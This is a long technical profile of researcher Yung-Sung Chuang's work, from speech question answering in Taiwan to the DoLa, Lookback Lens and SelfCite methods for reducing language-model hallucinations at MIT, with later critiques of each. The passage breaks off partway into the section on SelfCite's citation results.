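# Yung-Sung Chuang: from National Taiwan University to MIT CSAIL

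## Speech and language research at National Taiwan University, to 2021

Yung-Sung Chuang is a language-technology researcher best known for methods that reduce false statements by large language models. The main ones are DoLa, which changes how a model picks its words, Lookback Lens, which detects unsupported statements from a model's attention patterns, and SelfCite, which trains a model to cite the sentences behind its answers. All three are part of his doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026). He earned a bachelor's degree at National Taiwan University in 2020, then a master's in 2024 and a doctorate in 2026 at MIT under James Glass. His student papers in Taipei dealt with other problems, mostly speech or how a model handles several tasks.

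A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It processes the input text through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer uses attention to weigh the earlier tokens, with several attention heads doing this in parallel. The model then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding turns these probabilities into text; the simplest method appends the most likely token and repeats.

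A hallucination is plausible output that is false or unsupported by its source. Chuang divides hallucinations into two types. A parametric hallucination departs from real-world facts because knowledge is missing or weakly encoded in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a model might get the date of a treaty wrong from memory. A contextual hallucination departs from facts in the text given to the model, as when it gets the date wrong while summarising an article that states it correctly. Contextual errors matter a great deal in systems that rely on retrieval, which means finding passages relevant to a question, often so that a model can answer from them.

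After Taiwan, Chuang went to MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), home of Glass's Spoken Language Systems group. He was also an intern at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory.

### Degree and advisers

Chuang's first degree was in electrical engineering. As an undergraduate he worked on speech and text with Lin-shan Lee, Hung-yi Lee and Yun-Nung (Vivian) Chen, according to his laboratory profile, MIT CSAIL's *Yung-Sung Chuang*. Lin-shan Lee had taught at the university since 1979 and was a pioneer of Chinese spoken-language technology, according to the speaker biography in ISCA Archive's *Interspeech 2020* (2020). Hung-yi Lee's staff page, National Taiwan University's *Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅)*, lists spoken question answering among his research subjects. It also lists him as a visiting scientist from September 2013 to July 2014 in MIT's Spoken Language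 Systems group, which Chuang later joined.

In his thesis acknowledgments, Chuang calls his work with these three professors inspiring and indispensable, and says it led him to pursue a PhD. He adds that he could not have got into MIT without their guidance and encouragement. Acknowledgments tend to be generous, but the author lists of his papers are consistent with this account. Both Lees wrote SpeechBERT with him, and Chen wrote the lifelong-learning paper with him and a fellow student.

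### SpeechBERT

Spoken question answering means finding the answer to a question in a recording. It suits Chuang's interest, later described on his GitHub profile (voidism), in using machines to help people grasp large amounts of text and audio. The standard approach is a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and a text model then searches the transcript for the answer.

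If the recogniser writes down the wrong word, the text model cannot correct it because it has no access to the sound. Answers are especially likely to be misrecognised, since they are often names or rare words outside the recogniser's vocabulary. Engineers also tune the recogniser to get as many words right as possible, which does not always mean getting the important ones right.

Spoken SQuAD is an audio version of SQuAD, a standard set of questions about written paragraphs. The speech recogniser's word error rate on it was 22.73%, yet the answers to about 5,200 of the 10,600 test questions were missing from the transcripts. The dataset's makers dropped those questions.

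In *SpeechBERT* (2019), which appeared at the Interspeech conference in 2020, Chuang, Liu and colleagues tried to find answers directly in the audio. They described this as probably the first attempt at end-to-end spoken question answering. They started from BERT, a transformer trained by hiding 15% of the words in a text and having the model predict them from the words on either side. BERT represents each word as a vector of 768 numbers. Audio is harder to represent this way because the same word sounds different every time someone says it, and a recording does not mark where one word stops and the next begins.

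So the team first cut the training recordings into single spoken words by aligning them with their transcripts. One network compressed each spoken word into a vector *z*, and another tried to rebuild the original sound from *z*. Training penalised two errors at once:

- the squared difference between the original sound features and the rebuilt ones, Σ‖x − y‖², which makes *z* preserve the pronunciation;
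- the distance ‖z − Emb(t)‖₁ between *z* and the vector that the text model already held for the same written word *t*, which pulls *z* towards the word's meaning.

This puts the spoken and written forms of a word close together in one space. The team could then feed a single BERT both written text and spoken words, hide 15% of either, and train it to predict what was missing. Finally, the team trained the model on questions and answers. It learned to compute the probability that the answer starts or ends at each spoken word in a passage, so its answer is a stretch of the recording.

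Without the joint fill-in-the-blank stage, the F1 score, which measures word overlap between the predicted and correct answers, fell from 64.08 to 59.62.

The cascade, a BERT trained on recogniser transcripts, outperformed SpeechBERT on the 5,400 questions in the Spoken SQuAD test set. It reached an F1 of 68.22 to SpeechBERT's 64.08, and it matched the reference answer exactly in 56.28% of cases to SpeechBERT's 51.19%. But this test set contains only questions whose answers the recogniser transcribed correctly, which favours the cascade. Chuang and colleagues then tested both systems on the discarded questions, scoring them by how well the chosen stretch of audio overlapped with the true one, so that a misspelt transcript would not count against either.

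| Questions | Cascade, audio F1 | SpeechBERT, audio F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly recognised | 66.56 | 62.76 |
| Answer lost in recognition | 30.78 | 37.31 |
| All questions | 48.74 | 50.12 |

The overall gain is small, under one and a half points, but SpeechBERT did better where the recogniser had failed. When the team grouped recordings by word error rate, it overtook the cascade once that rate passed 40%. Combining the two systems raised the ordinary F1 on Spoken SQuAD to 71.75. Any two models together tend to beat one, so the team also combined two separately trained cascades as a control, which gave only 69.29. The difference is good evidence that SpeechBERT had learned something from the audio that the transcripts lacked.

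SpeechBERT was not entirely end-to-end, though, because at test time the recogniser still decided where each spoken word began and ended. The authors attributed the model's advantage on badly recognised audio to its never relying on the recogniser's output, which is true of the words but not of their boundaries. With boundaries from the correct text, SpeechBERT's F1 rose to 66.27, still below the cascade's. Training also required recordings with accurate transcripts, which many languages and settings do not have.

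### Lifelong Language Knowledge Distillation

Chuang's next paper as first author dealt with text. It addressed catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned on one task when it is trained on another. Retraining on all the old data along with the new is the obvious remedy, but this is not always possible when new tasks arrive over time.

Chuang, Su and Chen's EMNLP conference paper *Lifelong Language Knowledge Distillation* (2020) built on LAMOL, a method Hung-yi Lee had developed with Fan-Keng Sun and Cheng-Hao Ho. LAMOL recasts every task as question answering for one language model, and also trains that model to generate whole examples of the tasks it has learned. When a new task arrives, the model generates examples of the earlier tasks, and training mixes these with the new data. Chuang's experiments used a fifth as many generated examples as new ones.

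The addition was a teacher. For each new task, the researchers first trained a separate copy of the language model on that task alone. The main model then learned the task by imitating this teacher, a technique called knowledge distillation. Ordinary training presents only the correct next word. Distillation presents the teacher's whole spread of probabilities, and the loss at each position is

−Σₖ P_teacher(k) · log P_student(k),

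where *k* runs over the vocabulary. The student thus also learns which other words would have been reasonable. In two variants it trained on answers that the teacher had written, which are often simpler than the originals. Once the student had finished a task, the researchers threw the teacher away, so the method cost some extra training time but no lasting memory.

The authors used a teacher for the new task to protect the old ones, whereas earlier work in computer vision had used the old model as the teacher. They reasoned that a student that learns the new task efficiently disturbs less of what it has already learned. Their learning curves are consistent with this: scores on a new task rose faster in the first rounds when the student copied the teacher's probabilities. However, they did not directly measure how much the old knowledge was disturbed.

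The main test used three tasks: turning questions into database queries, summarising news, and tracking what a customer wants in a dialogue. The team used the small version of GPT-2 throughout and ran the tasks in all six possible orders. Plain training on one task after another averaged 23.4 out of 100. LAMOL scored 54.9 alone and 57.1 with the best form of distillation. A model that learned all three tasks at once, the usual ceiling for such methods, scored 57.8. Distillation also reduced the effect of task order, with the standard deviation across orders falling from 3.3 to 1.9.

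The gain depended on the order of the tasks, and most of it came in orders where LAMOL had forgotten a good deal. Imitating the teacher word by word raised the final dialogue score from 67.6 to 82.4 when the dialogue task came first and the database task last, but lowered the average from 56.6 to 54.7 when the two tasks swapped places.

A student model that imitates a teacher model might also copy its mistakes. Chuang and colleagues tested this on five text-classification datasets, splitting the test questions by whether the teacher had answered them correctly. With word-by-word imitation, the student's accuracy rose from 88.15% to 90.26% on the questions the teacher got right and did not fall on the others. The student had evidently kept some knowledge from other tasks that the teacher lacked.

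### Two collaborations of 2021

By then, speech researchers had produced many models that learn from unlabelled recordings, but they tested them on different data and in different ways. In *SUPERB*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) set up a common test of ten tasks, including recognising words and identifying speakers and emotions. Each model stays unchanged while a small add-on is trained for each task, so the score reflects what the model learned beforehand. The add-on for recognising phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, had an error rate of 82.01% with standard sound features as input and 4.75% with features from the large version of wav2vec 2.0. Chuang was one of seven equal contributors listed after the first author, Shu-wen Yang, in a team from six institutions. *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024) describes SUPERB as the most widely used benchmark for speech foundation models, and *Which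 Evaluation for Which Model?* (2025) still includes it in its catalogue.

The other project addressed bias in toxic language classifiers, which often flag harmless tweets because they mention a minority or use African American English. In *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021) trained a component to mask words whose link to toxicity changed from one group of tweets to another, leaving the classifier with clues that held across groups. False alarms on tweets with inoffensive mentions of minorities fell from 8.4% to 3.4%, while overall F1 fell by 0.7 points. For tweets in African American English, the better version of the method reduced false alarms only from 16.9% to 14.0%. Chuang and colleagues acknowledged that relabelling the training data, as Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Challenges in Automated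 Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, worked better for these tweets.

The toxic-language paper, dated June 2021, lists Chuang under both National Taiwan University and MIT CSAIL. He worked on it around the time he changed universities, with his Taipei advisers, Hung-yi Lee and Chen, his future supervisor, Glass, and Shang-Wen Li, who was then at Amazon and had already worked on SUPERB. Chuang began his doctorate in Glass's group that year. Hung-yi Lee had spent time in the group earlier and may have introduced them, but that is a guess.

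## First years at MIT and the DoLa decoding method, 2021 to early 2024

At MIT Chuang worked mostly on written text. His MIT CSAIL profile lists his main interest as representation learning, which looks for numerical forms of language that many tasks can use. Glass supported whatever topics he chose, and Meta researchers Shang-Wen Li and Wen-tau Yih also guided him early on. In his thesis Chuang thanks them for patiently refining his first ideas and for teaching him what makes a research question matter. Both co-wrote his 2022 paper on comparing sentences and his 2023 paper on search queries.

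### DiffCSE

A sentence embedding is a vector that represents a sentence's meaning, so a computer can compare two sentences by the angle between their vectors. SimCSE, then the best method for learning such vectors without labelled data, passes each sentence through BERT twice. Each pass switches off a different random set of the network's units, so the two vectors differ slightly. Training pulls these two together and pushes the vectors of other sentences away. But a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words, and this training doesn't specifically address the word that differs.

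In *DiffCSE*, Chuang, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) added a second task. They hid some words in each sentence, had a small language model fill the gaps, and trained another network to spot which words had changed. This network received the edited sentence and the vector of the original, but not the original. It did better when the vector held more detail, so training on its errors also pushed the encoder to include that detail. Rumen Dangovski had earlier applied the same principle to images, training a model to ignore some changes, such as a switch to greyscale, while registering others, such as rotation.

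On seven tests of how well sentence vectors match human ratings of similarity, DiffCSE raised the average correlation from SimCSE's 76.25 to 78.49 (on a scale where 100 is perfect). For "this is not a problem", the nearest sentence was "this is a big problem" under SimCSE and "i don't see why this could be a problem" under DiffCSE. Both methods failed on a double negative. In a small search test, DiffCSE ranked the right sentence first only slightly more often than SimCSE, 78.87% of the time against 77.84%.

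### Expand, Rerank, and Retrieve

The 2023 paper dealt with retrieval for question answering. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, so it can miss a good passage that uses different words. One remedy, generation-augmented retrieval (GAR), has a language model add text to the question, such as a guess at the answer.

In *Expand, Rerank, and Retrieve*, Chuang, Fang and colleagues (2023) found that retrieval accuracy depends heavily on which query expansion the model generates. On the Natural Questions dataset, GAR put a passage containing the answer in the top five for about 61% of questions. This rose to 82% when the team sampled 50 expansions per question and used the known answers to pick the best one.

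So they trained a second model to pick a good expansion without seeing the answers. To create its training data, they searched with every expansion and recorded how high the passage containing the answer ranked. The better of two versions also read the top passage that each expansion retrieved. This helps with a question such as where hops grow in the US, because choosing "Oregon, Idaho, Washington" over "Colorado, Arizona" requires outside knowledge.

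Top-five accuracy rose to 69.3% on Natural Questions and was roughly six to ten points higher than GAR's on three datasets the model had not trained on. The final answers improved more when the answering model read fewer passages. Exact matches on Natural Questions rose from 30.5% to 39.6% with ten passages, but only from 50.6% to 52.1% with 100.

### How DoLa works

GAR could often produce a good query that its default decoding did not pick. DoLa, short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, rests on a similar hypothesis, that a model may have the right fact in its weights and still output the wrong word. Chuang did most of the work during an internship at Microsoft in Redmond, with Pengcheng He and Yujia Xie. The other authors were Hongyin Luo, Yoon Kim and Glass. The paper came out in September 2023 and appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024.

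Earlier research had suggested that the lower layers of a transformer mostly handle things like parts of speech, while meaning and facts enter in the higher layers. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, as it answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. They compared the prediction each layer would have made with the last layer's prediction. For words copied from the question, such as "Nobel", the prediction had settled by the middle layers, but for the name Wole Soyinka and the year 1986 it was still changing near the last layer. The researchers reasoned that if facts enter in the later layers, the tokens whose probability rises between an early layer and the last are the ones the model's knowledge supports.

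DoLa turns this into a rule for choosing each token:

1. **Read early predictions.** Normally only the last layer's output goes through the vocabulary head, the final step that turns a vector into a probability for every token. DoLa also applies this head to earlier layers. It can do so without retraining because the representation changes gradually from layer to layer. Call the last layer's probabilities q_N and those of an earlier layer q_j.
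2. **Pick the early layer that differs most from the last.** The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖A) + ½ KL(Q‖A), where A is the average of the two distributions and KL(P‖A) = Σ P log(P/A). It is zero when the distributions are identical. The choice is made afresh for every token. Call the chosen layer M.
3. **Discard implausible tokens.** A token stays in only if its final probability is at least a tenth of the top token's.
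4. **Score the rest by log(q_N / q_M) and renormalise.** Since the exponential of the score is just the ratio q_N / q_M, each token's new probability is its ratio divided by the sum of the ratios.

The paper's example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a natural-sounding answer at every layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the upper layers. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

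| Token | Early layer | Last layer | Ratio | Probability under DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 | 6/7 |
| Spokane | 0.001 | 0.03 | 30 | 0 |

The rest of the probability is on tokens too unlikely to matter. Ordinary decoding would pick Seattle, but DoLa picks Olympia. The third step is necessary because Spokane has the highest ratio, but only because its early probability was tiny. The cut-off of 0.04 removes it. The cut-off also keeps DoLa from changing easy words, because when the top token is more than ten times as likely as the next one, it is the only candidate left.

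DoLa takes both the subtraction of log-probabilities and the cut-off from contrastive decoding, a 2022 method by Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues that compares a large model with a separate, weaker one. DoLa needs only one model, but it requires access to that model's internal layers, so someone who can see only the finished text cannot use it.

Chuang and his co-authors added a penalty on repeated tokens because DoLa sometimes made the model repeat earlier sentences. They also divided the model's layers into two to four blocks, depending on its size, and used validation data to choose the one block DoLa would search. The upper block worked best for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the lowest worked best for long passages and reasoning problems. Chuang later classed DoLa as fully unsupervised, which is true in that it involves no training, but someone still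 has to choose a block, and the experiments mostly used labelled examples for this.

The choice of layer within a block matters too. On news passages from FACTOR, where the model must pick the one accurate continuation out of four, LLaMA-13B scored 61.1% with ordinary decoding, 62.5% with DoLa, and 53.8% with a randomly chosen early layer. Using one fixed layer could beat DoLa, but the best one was the tenth on one sample of maths problems and the second on another.

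### Results of 2023

DoLa's main result was a gain of 12 to 17 percentage points on TruthfulQA for four sizes of LLaMA. The score is the share of answers that a version of GPT-3, trained for the purpose, judged both truthful and informative. Requiring both matters because "I have no comment" counts as fully truthful but not at all informative. The table gives the percentages before and after DoLa.

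| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.4 → 42.1 | 96.3 → 98.3 | 26.9 → 40.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 38.8 → 48.8 | 93.6 → 94.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 62.5 → 56.4 | 69.0 → 92.4 | 31.7 → 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 50.2 → 54.3 | 84.5 → 94.7 | 34.8 → 49.2 |

The two smaller models gained because more of their answers were true. LLaMA-33B gained the most because it declined to comment less often, on 8.2% of the questions with DoLa compared with 38.1% without it. More of its answers were useful, but a smaller share were truthful. The paper's statement that DoLa consistently raised truthfulness is therefore wrong for this model.

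Individual answers show both effects. LLaMA-33B said the Declaration of Independence was officially signed on July 4, 1776 under ordinary decoding, but gave the correct date, August 2, with DoLa. When asked about the effects of red shoes, it had no comment under ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it replied that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as false.

DoLa's other gains were smaller. Accuracy on StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning about facts, rose by 1.0 to 4.0 points. On the maths problems of GSM8K, the three larger models gained 1.3 to 2.8 points and the smallest lost 0.3. Contrastive decoding with LLaMA-7B as the weaker model did worse than ordinary decoding on GSM8K, and on TruthfulQA it made LLaMA-33B decline to comment more than 60% of the time. Another method, inference-time intervention, beat DoLa on the combined TruthfulQA score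 with LLaMA-7B, by 43.5% to 40.8%, but it needs training on labelled answers.

DoLa required little extra time or memory. It increased the time per token by 1% to 8%, and on LLaMA-7B it raised the extra memory needed during generation from 2.5% to 3.6%.

DoLa did not work on every model. In the third chapter of his thesis, Chuang reports that it reduced the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, from 41.0% to 22.2% on FACTOR's news passages. That is worse than guessing among four options. Chuang conjectures that small models learn too few facts for their layers to differ in a useful way. DoLa raised the combined TruthfulQA score of MPT-7B, a model from outside the LLaMA family, from 26.6% to 46.0%, with little change on reasoning and maths. So the method was not limited to LLaMA, though one extra model of similar size is limited evidence.

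DoLa can draw only on what the model has learned, whichever layer it uses, so it cannot correct a falsehood picked up in training or supply a missing fact.

### The objection from PruneCD

DoLa gets less useful information from the early layers of Meta's later models, according to Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*. The team, at Pohang University of Science and Technology in South Korea, found that the early-layer predictions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were almost flat. They measured this by entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when a model is confident and high when it spreads probability evenly. Over 1,000 trivia questions, entropy averaged 1.37 at the last layer and 11.75 at the early layer that DoLa used. A perfectly even spread over the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens would give 11.76. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's top 25 tokens was also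 in the last layer's top 25.

If the early layer gives every token the same probability, dividing the final probabilities by the early ones scales them all equally, so the most likely token remains the most likely. DoLa probably makes this worse by selecting the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's, because a flat distribution is about as different from a confident one as an early prediction is likely to be. Yu and colleagues found that DoLa often selected the earliest layer available.

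The original LLaMA may have suited the method better. In the Nobel Prize example, the earlier layers that differed most from the last on the four digits of 1986 were the 22nd and 24th out of 32, well above the bottom. This is one answer from one model, but it fits the idea that the contrast between layers was more useful in the original LLaMA.

PruneCD keeps DoLa's comparison but gets the weaker prediction by running the model to the end with a few layers skipped, instead of stopping at an early layer. To choose which layers to skip, the researchers removed one layer at a time and listed those whose removal most reduced multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA. In their first analysis, which simply skipped eight middle layers, the weaker prediction had an entropy of 2.27 and shared on average 15.5 of its top 25 tokens with the full model.

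They then compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, tuning each one on validation data:

| Test | Ordinary decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 88.86 | 79.11 | 92.78 |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 42.03 | 66.46 | 85.19 |
| TruthfulQA, combined | 37.34 | 52.58 | 79.04 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 67.00 | 67.29 | 67.49 |
| Natural Questions, exact match | 36.98 | 37.34 | 37.62 |
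| StrategyQA, accuracy | 75.41 | 73.41 | 76.55 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 77.18 | 78.17 | 81.43 |

In the study, DoLa raised the combined TruthfulQA score by 15 points, about the same gain as in 2023, and by 16 and 14 points on the two smaller Llama 3.2 models. The combined score here is the truthful rate multiplied by the informative rate, so its level is not strictly comparable with the earlier one. Truthfulness fell by 10 to 16 points on all three models, so the whole gain came from more informative answers, as it had with LLaMA-33B.

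It is unclear why DoLa changed these answers so much if its early layer was nearly flat. The entropy figures come from trivia questions, and the early layer may be less flat on TruthfulQA. The repetition penalty, which Yu and colleagues kept, could also have changed the output on its own. If the early layer is nearly flat on plain factual recall, DoLa should have almost no effect there, and it added about a third of a point.

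PruneCD's lead also calls for some caution. The layers it skips were chosen for their effect on TruthfulQA, the test on which it wins by most, and its advantage over DoLa in factual recall is less than half a point. The Llama models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, while the original DoLa experiments went up to 65 billion. Still, DoLa made three newer models less truthful, which is a serious problem for a method meant to reduce false statements. It also slowed decoding more than in the original tests, producing 30.8 tokens per second against 35.8 for ordinary decoding, a drop of 14%.

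Chuang submitted his thesis in December 2025, three months after PruneCD came out. The thesis chapter on DoLa covers LLaMA, MPT and GPT-2, and does not address the objection.

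## Checking answers against their sources: Lookback Lens and SelfCite, 2024 to 2025

DoLa works only with what a model has memorised. Lookback Lens and SelfCite deal with contextual hallucinations, in which a model departs from text it has been given, such as an article to summarise, search results, or earlier conversation.

In his thesis, Chuang argues that DoLa is the wrong tool for such errors because it relies on facts emerging in the later layers, whereas information from a supplied text reaches the answer through attention. So he turned to attention for his next project. An answer that follows its source can still be false, though. If an article misstates a company's revenue, a summary that repeats the figure counts as supported.

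### How Lookback Lens works

*Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a model is more likely to make something up when it attends less to the source and more to the words it has just generated. The team, which included Yoon Kim and Glass at MIT and two researchers at the University of Washington, presented the work at EMNLP that year.

Their measure is the lookback ratio. For one attention head, at one step of generation, it is

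A(source) / (A(source) + A(new)),

where A(source) is the average attention weight on each source token and A(new) is the average on each token the model has already generated. Suppose the source has ten tokens and the model has written ten more. If a head puts 20% of its attention on the source and 80% on the new text, the averages are 0.02 and 0.08, and the ratio is 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. With the split reversed it would be 0.8. The formula uses averages because a source is usually much longer than the answer, so it could collect more attention in total just by having more tokens.

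LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the model in the main experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 ratios for every generated token. The researchers averaged each ratio over a stretch of text to get a list of 1,024 numbers, v. A linear classifier then estimates how likely it is that the source supports this stretch:

P(supported) = σ(w · v + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A low probability flags the text as a likely hallucination.

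The original hypothesis did not hold for every head. Some heads received negative weights, meaning the text is more likely to be sound when they attend to what the model has just written. Chuang and his co-authors suggest that these heads may keep an answer consistent with itself. Detectors that used only positively weighted heads, or only negatively weighted ones, did worse than detectors that used the same number of heads from both groups.

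### Training data and detection scores

The team had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions. Each question came with three documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o then marked every unsupported stretch of text, and judged only 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers correct. In a check of 70 summaries, human judgments matched those of GPT-4o 97% of the time.

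HaluEval, an existing dataset of this kind, contained false answers from GPT-3.5 and correct ones from people. A detector trained on it might have learned to distinguish GPT-3.5's text from human writing, so the researchers generated their own data with a single model.

They compared Lookback Lens with a detector that uses the model's hidden states, the vectors that pass between its layers, and with an entailment model, which uses only the text to predict whether one passage follows from another. The table reports AUROC, the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random supported stretch of text above a random unsupported one, so guessing scores 50. Lookback Lens and the hidden-state detector were trained on one task and tested on the other, while the entailment model had already been trained on a large outside dataset.

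| Detector | Test task | Marked spans | Eight-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | Summaries | 85.3 | 66.1 |
| Lookback Lens | Questions | 82.0 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Summaries | 83.6 | 57.7 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Questions | 84.7 | 58.8 |
| Entailment model | Summaries | 76.6 | 57.1 |
| Entailment model | Questions | 58.6 | 61.8 |

The marked spans use GPT-4o's boundaries for each error. Those boundaries aren't available while a model is writing, so the eight-token windows are the realistic test. A score of 66 on that test beats the alternatives, but detection is still far from reliable. The thesis's conclusion quotes the 85% figure, which comes from the easier test on marked spans.

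When the training and test examples came from the same task, Lookback Lens scored about the same as the layer-28 detector on marked spans in questions (91.2 against 91.4) and higher on those in summaries (88.8 against 83.3). It scored well below the detector on eight-token windows, the realistic test, with 85 to 87 against 95 to 97. In that test, it held up better than the detector on a new task.

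### Choosing between continuations

The detector can also steer the model as it writes. The model samples eight possible continuations of eight tokens each, the detector scores them, and the best one joins the answer before the process repeats. The detector cannot choose single tokens because the model computes its attention before it picks the next token, so all the candidates for that token share the same ratios.

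One test article reported Beyoncé's concert income per city but not her total earnings. With ordinary decoding, the model wrote that she had earned an estimated $100m. The detector scored a continuation containing that figure at 0.05 and one about her endorsement deals and surprise album at 0.94.

Using Lookback Lens to choose among eight sampled continuations raised the share of correct summaries from 49.0% to 58.6% on 1,000 articles from XSum, a dataset of news summaries. This reduced the number of summaries with hallucinations by about 19%. An entailment model trained on about 731,000 examples did about as well, at 59.0%, while Lookback Lens was trained on 1,000 summaries. Choosing with hidden-state detectors gave no improvement, so sampling eight continuations was not enough by itself. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged these summaries, so the detector may have learned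 some of GPT-4o's habits of judgment.

The gain on Natural Questions was smaller, from 71.2% to 74.2%, and here hidden-state detectors did nearly as well, with 73.0% to 73.9%.

The researchers also moved the detector to the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, which has 1,600 heads. They ran both models on the same text and fitted a linear map from the larger model's ratios to the smaller one's, so they could use the old classifier without retraining it. It raised the larger model's XSum score from 52.9% to 56.1%, compared with 57.9% for a classifier trained on that model. When the task also changed from summaries to questions, the score fell from 74.0% to 73.7%. This is modest evidence that the method transfers between models, because both models belong to the same family.

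The classifier takes almost no time to run, but sampling eight continuations for every eight tokens slows generation. If all eight are wrong, the classifier can only pick the one it scores best. It also needs between 1,000 and 2,000 labelled examples, whereas DoLa needs no training. A high lookback ratio suggests that the source supports the answer but doesn't prove it, because a head may attend to the right passage while the model misinterprets it.

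### Later tests of the lookback ratio

In *AggTruth*, Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) at Wrocław Tech in Poland repeated the eight-token test on the same LLaMA-2 model with their own data. A Lookback Lens trained on questions scored 64 and 68 on two sets of summaries, close to the original 66. The result did not hold up in the other direction. A detector trained on summaries scored 52 on questions, and the classifiers Chuang's team had released scored 51, hardly better than guessing.

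A possible reason is that the lookback ratio counts attention to the whole prompt, including the instructions and the question, so different wording could shift it. Matys and colleagues counted only attention to the passage. The simplest version of their method, which adds up that attention for each head, scored 72 and 66 on the two sets of questions. They used GPT-4o for labelling too, and compared it with a human expert on 75 samples. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.7. That is decent agreement, but it leaves more room for labelling errors than the original 97% did.

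The gain on Natural Questions is more doubtful after the Wrocław result, because it depended on the same transfer from summaries to question answering that failed there. This problem doesn't affect the XSum improvement, since the detector was both trained and used on summaries.

*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) objects that Lookback Lens needs labelled examples and every attention head, and that full attention maps become impractical for long outputs such as code because their size grows with the square of the length. The objection about heads is overstated. In the original experiments, using only the 100 heads with the largest weights came within 2.5 points of using all 1,024 on marked spans. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026), which builds the ratio into a newer detector, also keeps only the most informative heads and reports no loss of performance.

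Popular fast implementations of attention do not expose the weights, so in practice reading them takes another pass through the model, as Buchmann and Gurevych note in *Citation Failure* (2025). This extra computation is a real problem, but researchers still use the ratio. *ToolHACE* (2026) adapts it to answers built from the output of software tools, and *LEMON* (2026) describes it in work on monitoring new models through their attention maps.

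### The SelfCite reward

Chuang argues that if a model is wrong even 1% of the time, readers still have to check everything, so it makes sense to help them check faster. A citation after each statement helps by pointing readers to the sentences that support it. But teaching a model to cite usually requires examples annotated by people or by expensive commercial models.

*SelfCite*, by Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues at MIT and Meta, introduced a way to score citations with the model's own probabilities. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. The US Air Force sponsored Chuang's work at MIT on SelfCite and Lookback Lens.

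In SelfCite every sentence of the source has a number. The model writes a statement, *r*, and then the numbers of the sentences that support it. Let *C* be the whole source, *E* the cited sentences, and *C∖E* the source without them. The reward has two parts:

- **Drop:** log p(r | C) − log p(r | C∖E). This is large if the statement becomes much less likely once the cited sentences are gone, which suggests that they were necessary.
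- **Hold:** log p(r | E) − log p(r | C). This is near zero or above if the statement stays likely when only the cited sentences remain, which suggests that they were sufficient.

In the sum, log p(r | C) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C∖E).

The paper's example is a statement about why cacti have spines. Its probability is 0.97 with the full source, 0.01 without the cited sentence and 0.98 with that sentence alone. In natural logarithms, the drop is 4.57 and the hold is 0.01, for a reward of 4.58. The full-source probability cancels out when the two are added, so scoring a citation takes only two probability calculations, neither of which uses the complete source.

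### Selection, training and the problem of length

The simplest use of the reward is best-of-N selection. For each statement, the model samples ten possible citations and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the statement. In a summary of a government report on privacy, one statement drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's first attempt cited 305 instead of 302 and received a reward of 0.547, while a candidate with the correct three sentences received 0.578.

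Sampling is slow, so the researchers also trained the model to cite well on the first attempt. They took 2,000 document-question pairs and had the model answer each question. For each answer, they made a second version with the same statements but with the citations that best-of-N had picked. They then used a method called SimPO to train the model to prefer the second version. SimPO does not need a reference copy of the model, which saves memory when the documents are long.

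This reward favours long citations. A model that cites the whole document gets a high reward, because removing the cited sentences leaves no text and keeping only those sentences preserves all of it, but the citation is useless to a reader. The team therefore rejected candidates of more than 384 tokens unless they were a single sentence. For training, they also evened out the number of cited sentences in each pair of answers, mostly by adding random nearby sentences to the citations in the worse answer, so that the model had to learn where to cite and not just to cite more.

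Training with this balancing raised the main score, F1, from 64.1 to 71.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. F1 combines recall (whether the citations fully support a statement) and precision (whether each cited passage is relevant). Without balancing, F1 fell to 60.5 and the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. Using 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 did not help either, with citations averaging 158.1 tokens and an F1 of 65.9.

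### Citation results and the Claude comparison

The main benchmark, LongBench-Cite, has five sets of long-document tasks and uses GPT-4o to evaluate the citations. The starting model was LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained to cite.

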